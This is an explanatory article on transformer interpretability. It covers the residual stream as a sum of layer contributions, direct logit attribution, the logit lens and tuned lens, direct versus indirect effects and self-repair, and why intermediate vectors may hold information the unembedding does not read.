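# The transformer residual stream as a sum, and why its intermediate vectors can hold information not aimed at the output

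## How a transformer builds its prediction by addition

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most later language models use only its decoder half, which processes text from left to right.

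A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text, and every layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses a fixed matrix to turn the total into scores for the next piece of text. It never applies that matrix to the earlier totals. Researchers mostly need experiments to find out what those earlier totals contain, though part of the answer follows from the arithmetic of the sum.

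### The parts

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Those figures come from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

The embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for the token at each position, and that vector, h_0, is the residual stream's starting value there. Vaswani and colleagues also added a vector that encodes the position. Some later designs supply the position inside the attention step instead.

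Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot products of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides them by a constant, and applies the softmax function (exponentiate every number, then divide by the total) to get weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. This copies some of the information at other positions into the current one, and the text determines which positions. Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions.

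The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward network") processes each position separately, using the same weights. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers in the inner layer, between the two matrices, are called neurons. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, the vector had 512 numbers and the inner layer had 2,048.

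Before a layer uses a vector, the model rescales it. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, give the standard operation as

LayerNorm(v) = γ ⊙ (v − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in v, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and the shift β and divides by the root mean square of the numbers in v. Below, norm(v) stands for either.

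The model's final matrix is the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final normalised vector is that token's score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

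### The running total

In most current models, layer ℓ applies its heads to the normalised vector norm(h_(ℓ−1)), adds their outputs to h_(ℓ−1), normalises the new total for the MLP, and adds the MLP's output too. Write a_ℓ for everything the layer adds, its contribution. Then

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ

and, substituting this into itself until the embedding is reached,

h_L = h_0 + a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_L

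where L is the number of layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote down the same expansion for image classifiers and contrasted it with a plain network, whose final vector is, leaving the nonlinear steps aside, a long product of matrices applied to the input. In a product, an early layer's output survives only in whatever form the later matrices leave it. In the sum it is still there as a separate term.

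The sum can be broken down further than whole layers. Vaswani and colleagues describe stacking the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix, which hides the additive structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits that matrix into one block per head and shows that the stacked version equals a sum of separate head outputs. So each a_ℓ is a sum with one term for each head and one for the MLP, and "contribution" can mean any of these.

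If the model had no final normalisation, the logits would also be a sum. Multiplying each contribution by W_U would give a list of scores, and adding the lists would give the logits. One of these lists, W_U h_0, depends only on the current token, so it can express at most which tokens tend to follow it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

The actual formula is

logits = W_U norm(h_L)

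and the normalisation gets in the way, though less than one might fear. Take a residual stream with only two numbers, RMSNorm without learned scales, and a token whose logit is simply the first number after normalisation. One contribution is (1, 1) and the other is (0, 6). The total is (1, 7), with a root mean square of 5, so the token's logit is 1/5 = 0.2. Without the contribution (0, 6), the total would be (1, 1), the root mean square 1, and the logit 1. A contribution with nothing at all in the token's direction has cut its logit by four fifths, only by making the whole vector longer.

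If we hold the scale fixed at its value in the actual run, 5 here, the split is exact again, with (1, 1) contributing 0.2 and (0, 6) contributing nothing. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the decomposition in this form, with the scaling as a separate factor that multiplies every term. LayerNorm behaves almost identically, because subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are both linear, and β only adds a constant. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) works through this case, where σ is again the only thing that makes one term's contribution depend on the others.

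Researchers use the split to find out which parts of a model write an answer, a method called direct logit attribution. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for instance, applies it to the margin between the logits of two labels that the model has learned to use from a prompt. The margin is exactly a sum of terms from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs, all divided by the same root mean square. In a Qwen model, 14 heads accounted for half of the part of the margin's swing that reached the logits directly, and it took 46 heads to account for 80% of that part.

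Fixing the scale is a choice, and it measures something slightly different from what would happen if the contribution were missing. How much the difference matters in practice is less clear. Encouragingly, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every layer normalisation from the GPT-2 models, and the largest model's cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.03. In the altered models, direct logit attribution needs no assumption about a scale.

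### Terms that depend on one another

The sum invites a picture of independent votes, each layer adding its own opinion to the pile. That picture is wrong in an important way. Write F_ℓ for the whole computation inside layer ℓ, normalisation included. Then

a_ℓ = F_ℓ(h_0 + a_1 + ... + a_(ℓ−1))

where F_ℓ also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, through the heads. F_ℓ is nonlinear, so its output does not break up into one piece for h_0, another for a_1, and so on. Change a_1 and every later term may change with it. The addition is linear, and the things it adds are not linear functions of each other.

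A contribution can therefore affect the prediction in two ways. Its direct effect is the change it makes to the logits through the sum, with all later contributions held fixed. Its indirect effect is the change it makes by altering what later layers add. Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects, so it can miss a contribution whose direct effect is near zero but which may still determine the prediction because a later layer computes something from it.

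In an analysis, one can remove some of the dependence by fixing the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without MLPs and noted that, leaving normalisation aside, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens if one records each head's attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in another. The logits can then be fully expanded into separate paths from input to output. This expansion cannot continue past the first MLP, whose nonlinear step remains even when the attention weights are fixed.

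Older evidence suggests that later layers may often depend only weakly on earlier ones. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, rewrote residual networks for images as collections of many paths of different lengths. They damaged the networks and concluded that the paths "do not strongly depend on each other". They also found that in a 110-layer network, most of the training gradient came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. The damage results show how well certain trained networks tolerate damage, but particular layers could still rely heavily on particular earlier ones. Language models would need separate tests before the finding could be applied to them.

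### Reading and writing

Each part of a layer starts by multiplying the (normalised) residual stream by a learned matrix and ends by multiplying its result by another. Elhage and colleagues call these operations reading and writing, and the words mean no more than that. Since reading is linear, it passes through the sum. For an MLP with input matrix W_I, and with the scale again held fixed,

W_I h_ℓ = W_I h_0 + W_I a_1 + ... + W_I a_ℓ

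Each neuron's input is the dot product of one row of W_I with the stream. If an early head writes along a direction u, a neuron takes in all of the head's output when its row points along u and none when its row is perpendicular to u. Multiplying a later layer's input matrix by an earlier layer's output matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the earlier layer's output feeds the later one, even with many layers in between.

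A subspace consists of a set of directions and all their combinations. A head with an inner width of 64 can only write into a subspace of 64 dimensions, in a stream that may have thousands. Two heads can therefore write into subspaces that do not overlap, and a later layer can read from one without being affected by the other. A layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is best thought of as a communication channel, because it computes nothing itself and is the only path from each layer's output to later layers.

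The residual stream has too few dimensions to give every signal its own direction. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain the same number.

Normalisation before each read does little to disturb the account. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) multiplies the fixed parts of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which the only thing separating what a layer reads from the raw stream is a single number, 1/σ, different for each input. That number scales everything a layer reads at a position by the same factor and leaves the proportions alone. (Subtracting the mean does make one direction, the one with equal entries everywhere, invisible to every reader.)

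The unembedding also reads the residual stream through its own fixed rows, but it reads only the final sum. A direction that strongly affects an MLP in layer 20 may therefore have little effect on the logits when the unembedding reads it.

### Where the addition came from, and why the position of the norm matters

Adding a layer's output to its input is older than the transformer. In *Highway Networks* (2015), Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber trained very deep networks by having each layer pass on a mixture of its input and its output. Learned gates set the proportions, an idea they took from the LSTM, an earlier design for sequences. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) dropped the gates and used the plain sum y = F(x) + x.

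He and colleagues then tested adding other operations to the path that carries x forward, and found in their experiments that it was best to add none. A 110-layer image classifier with nothing else on that path had an error of 6.61%. The error rose to 12.35% when they halved both the carried vector and the layer's output at every step, and to 8.17% when they put a normalisation after each addition.

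The original transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues, normalises after each addition. It computes LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where the sublayer is the attention part or the MLP. This layout is now called post-norm. The layout described earlier, called pre-norm, normalises only the copy that goes into a sublayer and needs one extra normalisation just before the unembedding.

The final vector of a post-norm model can still be written as a sum, but each normalisation rescales all the terms added before it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing transformer, gives this sum, in which the embedding's term is divided by the standard deviations from all the later normalisations, two per layer, and multiplied by their learned scales. In a 48-layer model that is 96 divisions, each by a number that depends on the input. The vector after layer 10 is therefore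 not simply the final vector without the later terms, as it is in a pre-norm model, because everything in it will still be rescaled dozens of times.

Model builders came to prefer pre-norm because it makes training easier, which has nothing to do with interpretation. Xiong and colleagues showed that post-norm models have large gradients near the output at the start of training, so they need a warm-up phase with very small steps. Without warm-up, a post-norm translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results without warm-up. *CoRect* (2026) calls pre-norm the prevalent architecture, so the plain sum is the right starting point for most models in use. Because pre-norm doesn't rescale the summed vector between layers, nothing bounds its length, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) points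 out. The longer the vector already is, the less a contribution of a given size changes it after normalisation.

### The logit lens

Split the final sum at layer ℓ:

logits = W_U norm(h_ℓ + a_(ℓ+1) + ... + a_L)

Now drop everything after h_ℓ:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

This is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes its output as what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. The lens is closely related to direct logit attribution. With RMSNorm, the lens at layer ℓ gives the sum of the direct effects of the embedding and the first ℓ layers, except that it divides by the length of h_ℓ, while attribution divides by the length of h_L. The two therefore rank the tokens in the same order and differ only in the scale of the scores.

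The logit lens often gives sensible results on GPT-2. nostalgebraist ran the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at intermediate layers, the final output was a comma, and the correct continuation was "billion". The model's final top token usually ranked near the top by the middle layers. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. In some other models the lens mostly returns the input token, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found for BLOOM 560M.

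One of nostalgebraist's examples is harder to explain as a guess that improves gradually across layers. The text opened with the remark that "plasma" sometimes means a state of matter. The next sentence repeated the words "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted that "plasma" would follow. But at that position, the lens ranked "plasma" low through most of the network and first only in the very last layers. Perhaps the middle vectors there already held the word in a form that the unembedding does not pick up. Or perhaps attention heads in late layers copied it from the earlier "plasma", where the lens showed the word unusually well preserved. The lens results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

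nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" with this limit in mind, expecting the vectors to hold other information that no list of token scores would show. The formula gives a score to every token whatever vector one puts into it, including a vector that later layers use for something else entirely. So if h_ℓ is not yet a prediction, what is in it?

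## Why an intermediate vector need not look like a prediction

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as it processed a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. At the word "chord", the lens gave "chord" up to layer 9, "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and "into", the next word in the article, from layer 18 on. At nearby positions, some middle layers gave "AddTagHelper" or "WebVitals", both programming terms. Across 1,000 passages, the lens tended to return the current token in early layers and the next token in late ones, switching around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B behaved similarly.

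A vector that decodes to "WebVitals" is probably still useful, since later layers build a reasonable prediction from it. There is a short argument that a transformer can have such vectors.

### Four premises

1. The training loss depends only on the final logits.
2. The model applies the unembedding only to the final sum.
3. Later layers read the residual stream through their own learned matrices, so they can respond to directions that the unembedding ignores.
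4. The residual stream has room for content in such directions.

If all four hold, training does not directly push h_ℓ to resemble a prediction, and a later layer can use content that the logit lens does not show. This makes such content possible, but only experiments can show whether trained models have any.

In ordinary training, if the next token in the text is y, the loss at that position is −log p(y), where p is the softmax of the final logits. Two models with the same final logits therefore get the same loss, whatever their middle vectors look like. The total loss adds up all positions, so a vector may also lower it by helping with later tokens. Some developers add a loss at intermediate layers so that the model can stop early on easy tokens, and the loss for those models also depends directly on the intermediate predictions. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tested a loss of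 this kind on 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, penalising every layer for any difference between its lens output and the final prediction. Without the penalty, the lens scores halfway through the model made an angle of 75° with the final scores. Increasingly heavy penalties reduced the angle to 45°, 24°, 18° and 15°, but the models became worse at predicting text. Training can thus make middle vectors look much more like predictions, but the ordinary loss does not reward this.

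By design, the model unembeds only the final sum. The logit lens also applies the unembedding to intermediate vectors, which it never received in training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out a simple way for this to go wrong. The lens replaces everything the later layers add with zero, but the average of what they add, taken over many texts, may be far from zero. If the last ten layers always add roughly the same vector, the correct logits may depend on it. An intermediate vector with no hidden content can then look unlike a prediction simply because that nearly constant vector is missing.

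An MLP's input matrix and W_U are separate sets of parameters, and nothing in the architecture makes their rows point the same way. Many models share one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding, though Lys and colleagues describe this as uncommon above 70 billion parameters. In a model with a shared matrix, h_0 points along the current token's row of W_U (leaving aside any position vector), which would explain why the early layers of Gemma-2-2B decode to the input. Sharing the matrix does not constrain the layers in between.

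The residual stream may have no direction that the unembedding leaves out completely. The largest GPT-2's unembedding has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each, and that many rows will normally span all 1,600 dimensions. Room for other information then has to mean directions to which the unembedding responds weakly. Elhage and colleagues looked for such directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, the embedding and unembedding vectors lay mostly within a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most dimensions for other uses. But the layers have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so this space is still small relative to the number of neuron outputs that have to share it.

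### Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum

One objection is that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum. If layer 5 writes something for layer 20 to use, it is still there when the unembedding reads the total, and it ought to disturb the prediction. Lys and colleagues raise a similar objection about the embedding itself. The identity path (the route that carries the vector forward unchanged) keeps passing on the current token when the output should be the next one, and they regard the leftover token information as interference.

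Information in the residual stream does not disappear on its own, but it can fail to affect the prediction in three ways. It may lie in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. A later layer may cancel it by adding its negative. Or it may raise all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

A model with three tokens, two layers and no normalisation is enough to show all three. The rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0, 1) for "cat", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "fish". The residual stream starts at (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, and so probabilities of 58% for "cat" and 21% for each of the others. The table shows three models that reach the same prediction in different ways.

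| | Layer 1 writes | Lens after layer 1 | Layer 2 writes | Final vector | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 0, 3, 0) | cat 58%, dog 21% | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 3, 0) | dog 84% |
| Model B | (4, 0, 0, 0) | cat 99%, dog 1% | (−4, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 0) | dog 84% |
| Model C | (0, 0, 0, 3) | cat 58%, dog 21% | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 3) | dog 84% |

In each model, one neuron in layer 2 is enough to turn what layer 1 wrote into a higher score for "dog". In Model A, the neuron reads the third number, 3, and adds it to the second. In Model C, it does the same with the fourth number. In Model B, its input is the first number minus 1, which is 4, and it subtracts 4 from the first number and adds 3 to the second. If layer 1 had written nothing, the neuron's input would be zero in all three models, and "cat" would still have the highest score.

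After layer 1, all three models contain the information that determines the answer. In A and C, the lens output has not moved. In B, it has moved far in the wrong direction, and someone looking at the lens would conclude that the model predicted "cat" with near certainty until layer 2 reversed the prediction. Nothing in the model corresponds to that reversal, because the first number just happened to be the one that layer 2 reads.

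Subtracting the average row of W_U from every row changes no prediction. In Model C, it turns the fourth column into zeros, so C becomes another case of an unread direction. If the rows of W_U span the whole space, at most one direction shifts all logits equally, so Model C's route is narrow.

Real models also normalise. With RMSNorm before the unembedding, "dog" would get 70% in Model B but only 61% in A and C, because the unused 3 makes their final vectors longer, and normalising a longer vector shrinks the differences between logits more. Removing old content therefore has some value even when the unembedding does not use it.

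Something like Model B's route may occur in practice. *What do your logits know?* cites experiments in which lens outputs at intermediate layers contained facts that the model had instructions not to reveal. The unembedding could decode these facts at those layers, but by the final layer they no longer determined the output.

### Direct and indirect effects

The three models differ in how the first layer's contribution gets to the logits, and researchers have a standard way to measure this. Replace one contribution a_i with another vector a′_i, perhaps the one that the same layer writes on a different prompt, and let the later layers respond, so that each later a_j becomes some a′_j. The final vector changes by

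(a′_i − a_i) + Σ_(j>i) (a′_j − a_j)

Multiplying this by W_U, with the normalisation scale fixed, gives the total effect on the logits. The term for a_i gives the direct effect, and the sum over later layers gives the indirect effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the same quantities as interventions. To isolate the indirect effect, one keeps a_i unchanged and sets the later contributions to the values they would have taken if a_i had changed.

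Direct logit attribution gets at the direct effect without any intervention. The score it assigns to contribution a_i for token k is

w_k · (γ ⊙ a_i) / σ

where w_k is the token's row of W_U and σ is the scale from the actual run. This is what the token's logit would lose if a_i became zero and nothing else moved. McGrath and colleagues then subtract the average score over the whole vocabulary, which disposes of equal shifts like the one in Model C.

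In Model A, layer 1 has a direct effect of zero on every logit and an indirect effect of +3 on "dog". The same is true in Model C after the subtraction. In Model B, the direct effect is +4 on "cat", and the indirect effect is −4 on "cat" and +3 on "dog". The total effect in all three models is therefore +3 on "dog". Someone using only attribution would miss layer 1's role in A and C and misjudge it in B.

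McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Replacing the contribution of an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. For the last layers, the effect was nearly all direct, as it must be when few layers come after them. This is good evidence that early contributions affect the output through what later layers do with them. It does not show whether those contributions sit in directions the unembedding does not read, as in Model A, or in directions it does read until something cancels them, as in Model B.

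For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, even though replacing a contribution removes its own share of the logit and may also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and some late MLPs lowered the answer's logit by less than before. At middle depths, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

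They explain this difficulty with the model y = x + f, where x is a contribution and f is a later layer's response. In cancellation, f is always −x, so y is zero whether or not x is removed. In self-repair, f is zero while x is present and supplies a replacement when x is missing, so y equals x before the removal and keeps the same value after it. The total effect of x is zero in both cases, even though x reaches the output only under self-repair.

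Direct effects can mislead just as badly. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution gives the head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, the score hardly changed, even though the head no longer received any information from the prompt. The same swap greatly changed the scores of other high-scoring heads, as it should. This head's score is misleading because later heads remove most of what it writes, so their direct effects largely cancel its own. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining attribution with interventions, which seems right.

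In Oskin's small models, the last few MLPs directly supply nearly all of the answer's logit, with the final MLP alone supplying about a third. Attention contributes essentially nothing directly. But attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and without it the model could predict only from the current token, so nearly all of attention's usefulness must be indirect.

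Oskin also measured the angle between the scores that each contribution would produce and the final logits. For attention, it was between 75° and 96° at every depth. The angle cannot establish Oskin's conclusion that attention writes in directions the unembedding does not read. In Model B, layer 1's scores of (4, 0, 0) are 72° from the final logits of (1, 3, 0), yet layer 1 adds 4 to the first token's logit. A wide angle shows that a contribution does not resemble the final logits, but the contribution may still promote other tokens. Oskin's own breakdown finds that many contributions do this and that these parts largely cancel by the end.

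### The case for gradual refinement

On a rival view, usually called iterative inference, middle vectors are rough versions of the prediction and each layer improves them a little. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) contrasts this with the circuit hypothesis, on which particular parts of a model do specialised jobs along separate paths. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist leaned towards iterative inference after seeing GPT-2's lens outputs converge.

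Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the view a mathematical footing. Let loss(h) be the loss one gets by applying the final classifier directly to h, and let g_j be its gradient at h_j, the direction in which it rises fastest. If each contribution is small, then approximately

loss(h_L) = loss(h_ℓ) + a_(ℓ+1) · g_ℓ + ... + a_L · g_(L−1)

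Training lowers the left-hand side, so it should make the dot products negative, meaning each layer moves the vector in a direction that lowers the loss. In a language model, loss(h_ℓ) is the loss of the logit lens, so the argument implies that the lens should improve from layer to layer. The argument assumes nothing about transformers except that each layer adds its output to the vector.

It leaves two gaps. First, only the total has to fall, so a layer can leave the lens loss unchanged, or raise it, if a later layer compensates. When the correct token is "dog", the lens loss goes from 1.55 to 1.55 to 0.17 in Model A, and from 1.55 to 5.01 to 0.17 in Model B. Second, each a_j depends on the contributions before it. Training can therefore strengthen an early contribution because it makes a later dot product more negative, even if that contribution leaves the lens loss unchanged. Layer 1 of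 Model A makes such a contribution.

The size of the gaps is an empirical question. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained residual networks to classify small images and found that the cosine between a layer's contribution and the gradient was consistently negative, most strongly in the upper layers. The lower layers fit the pattern less well. In two of the four designs, the first few layers changed the vector by up to twice its own length, and removing them made accuracy collapse. The researchers concluded that the lower layers build new representations and the upper ones refine them, so even in their account, refinement mainly describes the upper layers.

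*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. A cosine of that size is far larger than chance, since random vectors of the same dimension rarely exceed 0.0006, but it means that only 0.25% of the contribution's squared length lies along the gradient. This figure probably understates the refinement, because the gradient depends on which token happened to come next, and no layer has that information. Still, it leaves a lot of room for content that does not improve the current prediction to first order.

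The Pythia experiments also extended the damage tests from image networks to language models. Removing any single layer other than the first barely raised the prediction error. Refinement explains this well, because if every layer slightly improves a shared draft, losing one has little effect. *Is One Layer Enough?* counts self-repair as further support because it arises when several layers do similar work. Self-repair is weaker evidence than the deletions, since a specialised circuit with a backup component would behave the same way.

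*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites earlier work on several model families suggesting that early layers join word fragments and then build up features of the text, later layers combine the features into candidate tokens, and the last layers suppress whatever is irrelevant. If so, the stream holds a draft of the prediction only once candidates appear. In Oskin's models, this happened late. On average, the final top token became the lens's first choice and stayed so from layer 9.2 of 12, and at 39% of positions this happened only after the last layer.

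### The cost of turning a vector

It is a little surprising that the logit lens works on GPT-2 at all if intermediate vectors need not look like predictions. nostalgebraist raised this with a thought experiment about a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. If the reading matrices compensate for the rotations, and the last rotation leaves the vector in the basis the unembedding uses, the model loses no information and makes the same predictions as GPT-2. The logit lens would still return nonsense at every intermediate layer.

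GPT-2 is evidently not like that, and nostalgebraist gave two reasons. The first is the identity path. A layer that writes nothing leaves information in the direction where it was, so the basis stays the same unless the layers learn to change it. The second is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares (0.5) than a single weight of one (1), so the penalty seems to favour many small changes over one large one.

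The cost of a rotation is easy to work out. To turn h into a vector of the same length at an angle θ, a layer has to write the difference between the two. That difference is the third side of a triangle whose other sides are equal, and its length is

2 sin(θ/2) × the length of h

A layer that turns the residual stream vector by 90° without changing its length must add a vector 1.41 times as long as the stream vector. A 3° turn requires an added vector only 0.05 times as long, and thirty such turns in the same plane also make 90°. With the stream vector's length set to 1, the squared lengths of the added vectors sum to 0.08 for the thirty small turns and 2 for the single large one. *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) trains residual networks to keep this sum low.

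Weight decay supports the conclusion that sudden changes of basis are harder than gradual ones less well than it first appears to. If each layer used a single matrix, splitting a change across two layers would reduce the penalty. But each part of a transformer layer multiplies by at least two matrices in a row. With two matrices, dividing each by 1.41 halves the output and also halves the sum of their squared weights, so two such layers carry the same penalty as the one they replace. The remaining reason is that a sudden change needs a large output from a single layer. In a pre-norm model the stream tends to grow with depth, so a late layer would need a very large output to change the stream's direction sharply. Normalisation also removes the vector's length from the layer's input, so the layer cannot scale its output to match.

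The formula measures how hard it is to move information from one direction to another, so none of this applies to new content. A layer that computes something for the first time can write it along any direction just as easily, including one that the unembedding hardly reads, and the identity path will then keep it there without further computation. One can therefore accept the argument for a stable basis and still expect vectors like Model A's.

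nostalgebraist noticed something else that the case for small steps fails to explain. It predicts that early layers should look like the input and late ones like the output, with a gradual exchange in between. In GPT-2 the input seemed to vanish after the very first layer. Part of this came from the choice of measure. When commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input rather than with the output, the jump became much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. A fast jump remained all the same, and it fits with the outsized role of the first layers in Pythia and in the image networks.

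*Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) offers a possible theoretical reason. It analyses leaky ResNets, a variant of residual networks. One term of their training objective penalises fast movement and so favours a straight, slow path from input to output. Another term favours representations with few dimensions. In very deep networks, the best path therefore moves quickly into a low-dimensional representation, stays there for most of the layers, and moves quickly out at the end. The low-dimensional term comes from the weights needed to reproduce a vector from one layer to the next. A transformer's identity path does this without weights, so the result applies only loosely to transformers.

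Late layers seem to add the answer mostly as new content rather than rotate a finished answer into place. Between layers 8 and 11 of Oskin's models, the best-fitting rotation accounted for 38% of the change, and the vector became 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation leaves length unchanged. The directions that represented particular concepts did keep turning, by about 29° from one layer to the next, which moves a vector lying entirely along one of them by 0.50 times its length. Much slower turning would be enough to make the lens fail. In a 48-layer model, turning less than 2° per layer in a constant plane adds up to a right angle, and a vector at right angles to a token's row adds nothing to that token's logit.

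## What it means for layers to use a different basis

When the logit lens produces nonsense at some layer, researchers often explain that the layer uses a different basis, meaning that it stores information in directions other than those the unembedding reads. Directions that rotate gradually with depth would have this effect, but so would several other causes that involve no rotation and need different remedies.

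### Five ways to defeat the lens

Suppose an unembedding takes the score for "cat" from the first number in a vector and the score for "dog" from the second. If the final vector is (3, 1), "cat" scores 2 points higher than "dog". An intermediate vector could contain all the information needed for this result and still give a poor lens output.

Later layers may add the same vector, say (5, 0), whatever the text is. The intermediate vector is then (−2, 1), and the lens outputs "dog". Adding (5, 0) before unembedding corrects this offset.

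The intermediate vector may have a different scale, such as (0.3, 0.1) instead of (3, 1). This alone does no harm, because normalisation removes the difference. Scale matters when an offset must also be added, because an offset of (5, 0) would dominate a vector at a tenth of its proper size.

A few coordinates of an intermediate vector may be very large. Suppose the vector has a third number that the unembedding doesn't use, and this number is 100 at this layer but 0 at the end of the network. With RMSNorm, the final vector (3, 1, 0) gives "cat" a probability of 75%. The intermediate vector (3, 1, 100) gives it only 51%, because the large number dominates the root mean square, and dividing by that shrinks the other two. A matrix that multiplies the third number by zero before RMSNorm restores the 75%.

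An intermediate layer's directions may be rotated relative to those of the final layer. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), so the lens now scores "dog" higher by 4. Multiplying by the opposite rotation corrects this, as long as the rotation is the same for every text.

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. One such map per layer, followed by the usual normalisation, can undo all four of these differences.

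An affine map cannot always recover the answer from a layer that holds different information, from which later layers have yet to work out the answer. Suppose a text describes a pet by its sound, and the layer's vector holds two numbers, x and y. x is 1 for barking and 0 for meowing, and y is 1 if the text negates the verb and 0 otherwise. The answer should be "dog" for a pet that barks (1, 0) or doesn't meow (0, 1), and "cat" for one that meows (0, 0) or doesn't bark (1, 1). After any affine map, the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" has the form px + qy + r. This difference adds up to p + q + 2r over the two "dog" cases and to the same total over the two "cat" cases, so it cannot be positive in both "dog" cases and negative in both "cat" cases. An MLP can solve this problem because it has a nonlinear step. No map applied to this one vector, even a nonlinear one, can recover information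 that attention will only later bring in from another position.

An affine map can also compute some of what the later layers would compute. For example, a matrix can turn the embedding of "Barack" into a vector that favours "Obama". If a map trained on early vectors predicts "Obama", it may have converted a prediction that the layer already stores in unfamiliar directions, or computed one from the current token. Its success shows only that the layer holds enough information for an affine map to make the prediction.

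### What "no privileged basis" allows

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Let R be a rotation. Replace every writing matrix W_O, including the embedding, with R W_O, and every reading matrix W_I, including the unembedding, with W_I Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Each vector h becomes Rh, and each layer reads

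W_I Rᵀ R h = W_I h

exactly as before. Normalisation causes no trouble, since RMSNorm depends only on a vector's length once its learned scales have moved into the reading matrices. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect the 138th number in the vector to mean anything in particular.

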